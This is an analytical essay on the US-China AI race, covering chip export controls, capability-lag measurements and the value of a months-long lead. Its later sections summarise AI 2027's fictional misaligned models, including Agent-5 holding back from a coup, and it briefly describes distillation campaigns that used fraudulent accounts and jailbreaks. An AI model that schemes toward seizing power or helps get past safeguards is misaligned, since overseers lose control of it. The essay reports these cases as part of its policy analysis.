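The total is about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million for the whole world. About half of the total comes from smuggling and remote access, the two routes Anthropic wants to close. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need for training and everyday use, also came to about 2.8 million. Still, the smuggling figure is uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China.

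ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use the remote chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. If the report is right, distance isn't much of an obstacle.

Anthropic also cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives higher ratios. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the American advantage in chips made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times with no exports or smuggling, and an earlier IFP report put it at 31 times. IFP's ratios count only one year's chips, not the older ones China already has. By ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world has about six times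 as much compute as China today, and ending remote access alone would raise that to about ten, so 11 looks reasonable for a world with tight controls.

### Has Washington closed the loopholes?

American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026, the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would change that, but the Senate hadn't passed it when Anthropic's paper came out. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), if the Commerce Department wrote rules under the act, cloud companies would have to check that their customers were not restricted.

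On 31 May, the Commerce Department clarified that selling high-end chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China requires a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, concludes that American companies may have sold these subsidiaries an unknown number of chips for more than a year. The buyers can keep using them. In September, the research group C4ADS (2026) found that smugglers were still moving Nvidia chips to China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

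Washington has also loosened some controls. In January, it wrote a rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains. IFP estimated that unlimited H200 sales would shrink the American advantage in 2026 chips to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. But on 22 April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia hadn't sold any H200s to China because Beijing wouldn't let Chinese companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

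### What is known about distillation?

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

All three wanted what Anthropic considers Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, using software tools and working through multi-step tasks. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave it examples to train on. It also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

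Claude isn't sold in China, so the labs went through companies that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses and other request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI accused DeepSeek that same month of distilling its models.

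The US government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that groups based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) to copy American models. According to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026), he said the copies don't fully match the originals but let their makers offer comparable products far more cheaply. He promised to share intelligence with AI companies and to look for ways to hold the copiers accountable.

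The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the attackers and would create a public list of them. It would let the president impose sanctions but wouldn't require it. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the memo as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open-source models.

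None of this shows how much ability the copying transfers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a legal analysis that supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability was transferred either. DeepSeek had about one ninetieth as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax did, although it may have taken much more from OpenAI. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the model's launch, but hasn't published an estimate of how much the model gained. In September, American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development, a much stronger claim than Kratsios made in April.

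Measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the labs themselves could easily do. Rivals cannot distill a new model during the months when an American lab is using it only internally. American companies can also lengthen their lead without any new law by restricting access to their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

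### Would closing both channels add up to a year?

A rough calculation from the compute figures, which Anthropic doesn't make, gives a lag of about 12 to 20 months. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. At that rate, a lab with one eleventh of the leader's compute has what the leader had 20 months ago, and it is 20 months behind if its algorithms are also that old. If its algorithms are as good as the leader's are today, they make up for some of the missing compute. The lag would then be about 12 months, assuming that the compute needed halves every eight months, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite.

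| American compute advantage | Lag if Chinese labs have equally good algorithms | Lag if their algorithms are equally far behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenBrain and DeepCent, August 2027) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 times (based on ChinaTalk's estimate for today) | 9 months | 15 months |
| 11 times (Anthropic, with tighter controls) | 12 months | 20 months |
| 21 times (low end of IFP's range) | 15 months | 25 months |
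| 49 times (high end of IFP's range) | 19 months | 33 months |

At 11 times, the result is close to Anthropic's range. But the same method gives a lag of 9 to 15 months for today's compute gap, which is longer than most observers estimate. The grader of *Situational Awareness* mentioned earlier put the best Chinese models three to six months behind. Anthropic would attribute the difference to distillation. Another possible explanation is that Chinese researchers get more out of each chip.

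A third is that the leading Chinese labs have a larger share of their country's compute than the leading American labs have of theirs, while the table assumes equal shares. Each time the Chinese lab's relative share doubles, the lag falls by about three months in the middle column and six in the right-hand one. Beijing could concentrate compute further. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, it has been building a national network since 2022 that pools computing power much as an electricity grid pools electricity.

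Moving from a sixfold to an elevenfold advantage adds only three to five months to the present lead of six months, for a total of 9 to 11. To reach 12, ending distillation would have to add at least one to three months, which is quite plausible. To reach 24, ending distillation and any other effects would have to add more than a year, and nothing Anthropic has published supports a figure that large.

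Anthropic might answer that AI-run research will widen the lead further, but faster research doesn't automatically make a lead longer in months. In *AI 2027*, the calendar lead stays at two or three months even after AIs take over the research. However, DeepCent is much better placed than a Chinese lab in Anthropic's first scenario, because it has a stolen model and half of OpenBrain's compute.

### Can we trust Anthropic on this?

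Anthropic would gain if Washington held back its Chinese competitors, many of which sell cheaper models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls the paper dogmatic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain about copying, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. He also thinks the paper has met little criticism because many qualified critics work for Anthropic or hope to. The paper came out on 14 May, the date planned for a summit between Trump and Xi, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the timing was no coincidence.

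This objection doesn't undermine the chip figures, because McGuire and Epoch AI arrived at them separately. The distillation figures are harder to defend because they come from Anthropic's own logs, and OpenAI and Google, which have made similar accusations, have the same commercial interest. Just Security notes that the debate up to April rested on disclosures by the companies whose models had been copied. The assessment that the House bill requires would give the public a second source.

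Chips may also not be the main thing holding Chinese labs back. In testimony to a House committee, Chan lists limited capital alongside limited compute, and says Beijing cares more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about racing to AGI. If money is the problem, gaining or losing chips would affect Chinese labs less than Anthropic thinks. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones do, but McGuire thinks this is mainly because the Chinese companies can't get the chips to fill them.

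### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Ding worries that export controls push China to build its own advanced chips and a supply chain that later controls can't affect. Chinese suppliers are gaining market share in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a projection that they will take about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* adds that strict controls shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and may not work.

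Anthropic replies that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the US export controls, and that Chinese chipmakers are still stuck. IFP thinks Beijing would keep requiring companies to buy Chinese chips no matter how many American ones were on sale. Beijing's refusal to let companies buy the H200 supports that view, although it might have been less likely to refuse if it had never faced export controls.

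The timing also supports Anthropic's forecast, at least up to 2028. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expects factory capacity for processors to stop limiting Huawei's output, but memory still limits it. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked processor layers for that year, and stacking is its main hope of making up for the chipmaking tools it can't buy.

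If the controls speed up China's chip industry, most of the harm to the United States will come after 2030. Ding thinks AI will take a decade or more to change the balance of power between countries, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In that case, the later harm would matter more. Anthropic's argument depends on transformative AI arriving by about 2028, and Ding points out that in January 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it in 2026 or 2027.

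Brookings makes a similar argument about timing, but bases it on a claim that AI progress has plateaued, which is hard to reconcile with developments in 2026. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is good evidence against a plateau, but weaker evidence that transformative AI will arrive by 2028.

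## How long have measured leads lasted?

*AI 2027* has China about six months behind the United States in mid-2026, and in May 2026 Anthropic put the real American lead at "at least several months". Most attempts to measure that lead put it at four to eight months. The shorter figures tend to come from easier tests or a loose definition of catching up.

### From test scores to months

One way to measure a lag is to compare the dates when each side reached the same score. If a Chinese model that comes out in June gets the same score as the best American model of the previous December, the Chinese lag is six months.

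The other way is to divide the gap in scores by the leader's yearly progress. This needs a single scale, and the most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number per model. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a model 5 points behind the leader is 5/15 of a year, or four months, behind.

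Dividing the score gap by the yearly rate of progress gives the right answer only if progress is steady. If the best score were rising by 30 points a year, the same 5-point gap would be a two-month lead. Date matching doesn't require steady progress, but its results jump because the best score rises only when someone releases a new leading model.

The lag of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released on 19 May 2026, depends on how it is measured. The model scores 153.2 in Epoch AI's table, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed six months earlier with 153.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 when Qwen came out, and at 15 points a year that 8.1-point gap is about six and a half months. But Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By that rule Qwen is level with Gemini 3 Pro, and the Americans pulled ahead only with GPT-5.2 Pro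 in December 2025, so the lag is just over five months.

### What the main series show

Epoch AI has separate series for Chinese models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It compares the open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Its newer estimates are in *Open-weight models*.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability.

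| Source | Comparison | Period or model date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average (7 points) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (8 points, 90% range 7 to 11) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | About 8 months |
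| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four months is low because of how it defines catching up. Epoch AI recalculates every model's score many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. A model that is probably worse can therefore still count. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. That is closer to the 6.4 months implied by an 8-point gap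 in scores at 15 points a year.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over five months.

The 14-month lag in the Chinese series dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. It is the only figure in the table within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for in 2028.

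CAISI scores models much as a school exam scores students. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark task and the ability of each model that best explain which models solved which tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, give or take 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro's closest American equivalent was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

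UK AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best American models from four months earlier. One of the networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best American model at hacking even when it was new. So V4 Pro's lag on long tasks must be more than seven months, which is outside UK AISI's headline range. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. But the race scenarios are about AI that can carry out long projects, so the long tasks may be the better guide.

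### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of coding the front end, the part of a website that users see.

Another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, ranked Kimi K3 behind only those two models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so comparing the dates gives a lag of about five weeks on that index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

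Government testers got a different result. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test with 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The leading models did so for about 20 of the 41.

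These results cover only hacking, and the two institutes called them preliminary and didn't convert them into months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He thought the lag had shrunk, but added that "the months are denser now", meaning that each one contains more progress.

Kimi K3 is clearly a strong model, but the claim that it erased the lead depends on the tests where it did best.

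### How long does a leader stay in front?

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus. According to Epoch AI, their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

These figures make the leading company's position look less secure than it was. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. It also counts a change when a company's new model passes its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 passed it, so OpenAI led for more than six months before Google passed it in March 2025. GPT-5's 61-day lead ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro.

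In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind in mid-2026. That gap can be compared directly with Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points. The last column converts each gap in points into months, at 15 points a year.

| Company and model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
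| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.2 |

The decimals are there only to show the arithmetic. Epoch AI's range for a single score is about 10 points wide, although the models share some of this error, which cancels out when they are compared.

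AI 2027, published in April 2025, was about right on the Chinese lag. Its range for American rivals also fits Google, Meta and, roughly, xAI. It was wrong about the closest race, because OpenAI had an American rival within about a week, while OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leader, has none within three months.

The leading Chinese company also keeps changing, so no single company has played the role of DeepCent. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when CAISI tested it in November 2025. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested. Z.ai overtook DeepSeek in June, and Moonshot regained the lead on hacking in July.

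### What the public scores miss

All these lags compare release dates, but the scenarios are about what companies have in-house. The in-house lag is the measured lag plus the time the leader waited before releasing its model, minus the time the follower waited. If American companies wait four months and Chinese ones wait one, a measured lag of six months means an in-house lag of nine.

The measured lead of OpenAI's o3 is four months longer if counted from publication rather than release. Epoch AI's table dates its publication to December 2024 and its release to April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score in January 2026, 13 months after publication and nine months after release. The released version may have differed slightly from the one OpenAI first announced, so 13 months could be too long.

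Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. If that model would have beaten Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 lagged by about three months rather than five weeks. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also holds back Agent-2 from general release, so outsiders cannot test it.

Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. On one of the non-public tests, which required models to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. The two were only six points apart on a well-known set of science questions.

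The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, finds that developers report scores about 5 percentage points higher than independent testers do. American and Chinese companies exaggerate by about the same amount, so this alone doesn't distort the gap between them. The choice of benchmark does distort it, and SPAR's estimates of the gap differ almost fivefold depending on the measure.

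Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models vary with the measure used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's tests put it about six months behind. On Epoch AI's index, it scores just below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months old. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post that repeats the calculation for many models, also gets noticeably different curves from the two indexes.

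Some errors make the lag look too long. People who run private benchmarks on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that those companies may serve a worse version of the model. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's published scores. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune its setup to get their best performance.

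CAISI isn't neutral either, since NIST says it is supposed to help "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But the British institute ran its own tests and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, which makes a biased result less likely.

Distillation may help explain how Chinese labs have stayed so close even though Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It also makes the measured lags harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may let a model match the leaders' scores on standard benchmarks without matching their underlying ability. If so, the measured lag partly reflects how easily a follower can query the leader's models.

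### Chinese models and open-weight models

People often quote the lag of open-weight models as if it were China's. The two are close because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But OpenAI has published an open-weight model, and Alibaba sells Qwen3.7-Max only as a service. In June 2026 Qwen3.7-Max scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model.

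Epoch AI's average lags up to late 2025 are three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. Much of the difference probably comes from the open-weight figure's looser rule for catching up. The early years may explain some of the rest, since Meta's open-weight Llama models were already available while Chinese developers took until May 2024 to pass GPT-4. Seven months is the better of the two figures for how far behind China is, though its series stops in late 2025.

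### Would the same lags hold if AI did the research?

The measured lags come from a time when people did most of the research and leading companies soon sold access to their best models. Neither condition would hold for a leader that automates its research and keeps the resulting models in-house.

If a follower is 8 points behind while both sides gain 15 points a year, the lag is 6.4 months. Suppose the leader's AI then triples its pace to 45 points a year while the follower keeps its pace. Six months later, the leader is 23 points ahead, and the follower has only just reached the level the leader had when it sped up. Comparing the dates when each side reached that level still gives a lag of 6.4 months, although the follower now needs about 18 months to reach the leader's current level.

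The standard way of measuring a lag would show nothing unusual for the first six months of a sudden acceleration. The gap in points would show it immediately, but only if the leader let somebody test its models. If the follower's research sped up too, the lag could stay at six months or shrink.

GPT-4 is the nearest thing to a precedent for a sudden jump by one company. The closest American rival took almost a year to catch up, and China took 14 months. But the field was smaller then, and the index doesn't cover models from before 2023, so it can't show how big a jump GPT-4 was.

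The jump in hacking ability in April 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI produced Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could be a second precedent. UK AISI warns that its range of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open models will match those two, because it comes from comparisons with models from February 2026 or earlier. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models, which puts it level with those of about mid-April at the latest. That is too close to the jump to tell whether the followers have matched it.

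## What is a lead of a few months worth?

Most measurements put the American lead over China at four to eight months. Its value depends on what the leader can do with it. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* describe two uses. The leader could turn its better AI into power over the rival, or it could take the time to make sure its AI is safe before going further. It can't use the same month for both, because the rival catches up while the leader runs its safety checks. Both uses also depend on AI speeding up AI research, because without it a six-month lead is worth six months of ordinary progress.

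### How months could decide a war

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness uses the 1991 Gulf War as its model of a decisive lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. Its lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology had given it guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in dust and darkness.

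The table compares leads in AI with that. The middle column assumes, roughly as Aschenbrenner does, that AI speeds up military research tenfold. The right-hand column uses an estimate from *AI 2027* that an economy of robots building robots would double in about a year. It assumes that both countries start with robot industries of the same size, but that one starts later.

| Lead | Lead in military technology | Size of the leader's robot industry compared with the rival's |
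|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 5 years | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 years | 2 times |
| 24 months | 20 years | 4 times |

A lead of a few months falls far short of the 20-year technological lead in the Gulf War. For six months to be worth 20 years, military research would have to run at 40 times its usual speed. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 in August 2027, but that applies only to research on algorithms, which takes place inside data centres. Developing a new missile also requires engineers to build and test it.

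The argument that a lead of a few months matters relies on hacking, which Aschenbrenner thinks could disable older militaries. In *AI 2027*, American officials ask in August 2027 whether a six-month lead would be enough to do this. Hacking needs no factories, and an AI can run as thousands of copies at once. In the scenario, even Agent-2, which is slightly worse than the best human hackers, can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. A much better model six months later might break into systems that its rival's AI couldn't recognise as vulnerable.

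The story never answers the officials' question, though, and they ask it when the American lead is two months. The one large cyberattack they have tried by then, on DeepCent after the theft, did no serious immediate damage because China had disconnected its main site from outside networks. Disconnecting an army's radar and communications would be harder than disconnecting a single data centre. But a rival that expects such an attack can prepare backups, and a hack that blinds an opponent for a week is useful only to a country that is ready to act within that week.

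### Slow armies, slow factories and nuclear weapons

Armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Jeffrey Ding, the critic of Anthropic's paper, expects any shift in the balance of power to take a decade or more. In *AI 2027*, adoption is also slow at first. The Pentagon is buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but its procurement rules slow integration.

Economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, which measures what AI models can do, give a different reason for doubt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They separate the narrow abilities that help an AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its broad abilities improved at the usual pace. They think the narrow gains would probably extend to other work where results are easy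 to check, including much of mathematics and programming. Hacking fits that description because the attacker quickly finds out whether an attack worked, but planning a military campaign does not.

*AI 2027* suggests that fear of the rival would overcome the delay. In its race ending, American generals dislike taking humans out of the loop, but their AI's warnings about Chinese weapons persuade them within months. This is believable, and it applies to both sides, since the Chinese AIs are giving Beijing the same advice.

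Factories are harder to speed up. *AI 2027* estimates that the United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the slowdown ending, forecasts in February 2028 put production at a million robots a month by the middle of the year. *AI 2027* admits that no industry has converted its assembly lines this fast, but thinks superintelligent managers could do it by guiding each worker by phone and tracking every supplier. As a precedent, it cites, "with a massive grain of salt", a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time.

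Even at that speed, a lead of a few months is too short to secure a large industrial advantage. In the race ending, OpenBrain has Agent-5 in November 2027, and the American and Chinese factories reach a million robots a month about a year later. DeepCent gets its own superhuman AI in early 2028, so both countries spend most of that year building. An American head start of three months would give the United States about 19% more robots if the two industries began at the same size. China's might begin larger, since according to Aschenbrenner it added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. A Chinese robot industry that began 20% larger would cancel the head start.

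Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a couple of years would let the leader find the quietest submarines with better sensors, sabotage missiles with swarms of mouse-sized drones and shoot down any missiles that were left. As evidence for missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three out of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

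Finding and destroying the weapons before the rival could launch them would have to go almost perfectly. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker gets all 100 only 37% of the time. To get all of them 90% of the time, it needs a 99.9% chance against each. Hacking the rival's command system might disable every launcher at once, and Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of deactivating them remotely. But the attacker would have to risk its own cities on a method it had never been able to test.

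A rival that sees this coming may act first. In *AI 2027*, the American model Safer-3 warns the President that China could go to war, possibly nuclear war, to stop the United States from gaining a crushing advantage. The misaligned Agent-5 holds back from an open coup, partly because humans still control nuclear weapons. Neither document shows how a lead of two to eight months could overcome a nuclear deterrent. A lead of several years might be enough if military research did speed up tenfold and the rival did nothing in the meantime.

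### Can a leader spend its lead on caution?

The argument for using a lead on safety is simpler, since a leader with time to spare can stop and check a suspicious model. Situational Awareness treats a lead of one to two months as leaving no margin and a lead of one to two years as leaving a reasonable one, so a lead of four to eight months falls in between.

How long a lead a company needs depends on how long its safety work takes. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain loses about three months by switching to a safer design. Its researchers train many versions that turn out to be misaligned, read each one's plain-English reasoning to see what went wrong, and change the training method. The last stage, from Safer-1 to the aligned Safer-2, takes about a month.

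A month is very little time for alignment work, but AI 2027 makes the schedule plausible by giving the researchers AI help. Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic research about 20-fold. If it speeds up alignment work equally, OpenBrain can do about 20 months of human-pace research in that month. If it doesn't help with alignment at all, the same work would take OpenBrain about 20 months, and a lead of a few months would be too short.

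Alignment research probably speeds up less than other AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making models run faster. A model's honesty is among the hardest things to check, and the training process in *AI 2027* keeps failing to produce it. There is some evidence on the other side in IFP's 2026 report on automated AI research, which describes a project on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers managed 23% in a similar five to seven days. But progress on that problem could be scored, which makes it easier than most of the safety work that a pause would be for.

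Leaders also have to be willing to use the time. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, they refuse to pause in October, when their two-month lead is too short, and again in November, when they are three months ahead and winning. The October refusal makes some sense if caution would delay them by three months. In November, China offers to pause as well, and a pause that both sides kept to would preserve the US lead. By then, OpenBrain's leaders and the President want to use the lead to win, and they turn the offer down without testing whether anyone could verify a pause.

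In its summary of lessons, AI 2027 predicts that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. But it is a story, so it can't show how real leaders would behave.

If a lead of a few months could win a war, it is harder to argue that the leader should use that lead for a pause. A six-month pause would give up a possible victory, and leaders would be reluctant to take it. If a few months can't decide anything, a pause does little harm, but neither does falling a little behind, so there was less reason to race in the first place. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem only by assuming a long lead. After a six-month pause, his two-year lead would still be longer than the "mere months" he thinks might be decisive, while a six-month lead would be gone.

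IFP suggests a way to use up less of the lead. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP thinks "pacing" is too vague and proposes a definition in which the government would identify dangerous kinds of automated research and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and chips into safety research or into putting existing AI to use. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

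A leader that shifted resources would lose ground to a rival that didn't, so IFP wants the United States to extend its lead through tighter chip controls and better protection for model weights, while working with China on verification. IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stayed exponential, but doesn't answer the question. Governments usually take longer than a few months to set up a scheme of thresholds, incentives and inspections.

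### Is AI speeding up its own research?

AI systems help with AI research. According to IFP, Anthropic's models are now better than human researchers at speeding up AI training when both have the same time limit. They have also improved quickly at open-ended problems from Anthropic's own work, where nobody has specified the method.

It is much less clear that this help has made progress faster. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a higher trend line than earlier models. Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that it found no sustained doubling of its own development speed. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one strong model can raise a company's trend line once without making the next model arrive sooner.

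Progress could also be steady even if AI is helping a lot. In most industries, improvements get harder to make as the easy ones run out, so a constant rate of progress takes more effort every year. AI may be supplying some of that extra effort.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a test. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

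strength = (return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability)

The first quantity is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every time effort doubles, this ratio equals 1. The other two are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If the product of all three is above 1, each improvement sets off a larger one and progress speeds up by itself. Below 1, improvements shrink and progress slows unless companies keep adding chips and people.

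They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that the product reaches 1 if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The real figure since coding agents arrived has been about 9%, judging by how much AI is reported to speed up engineers.

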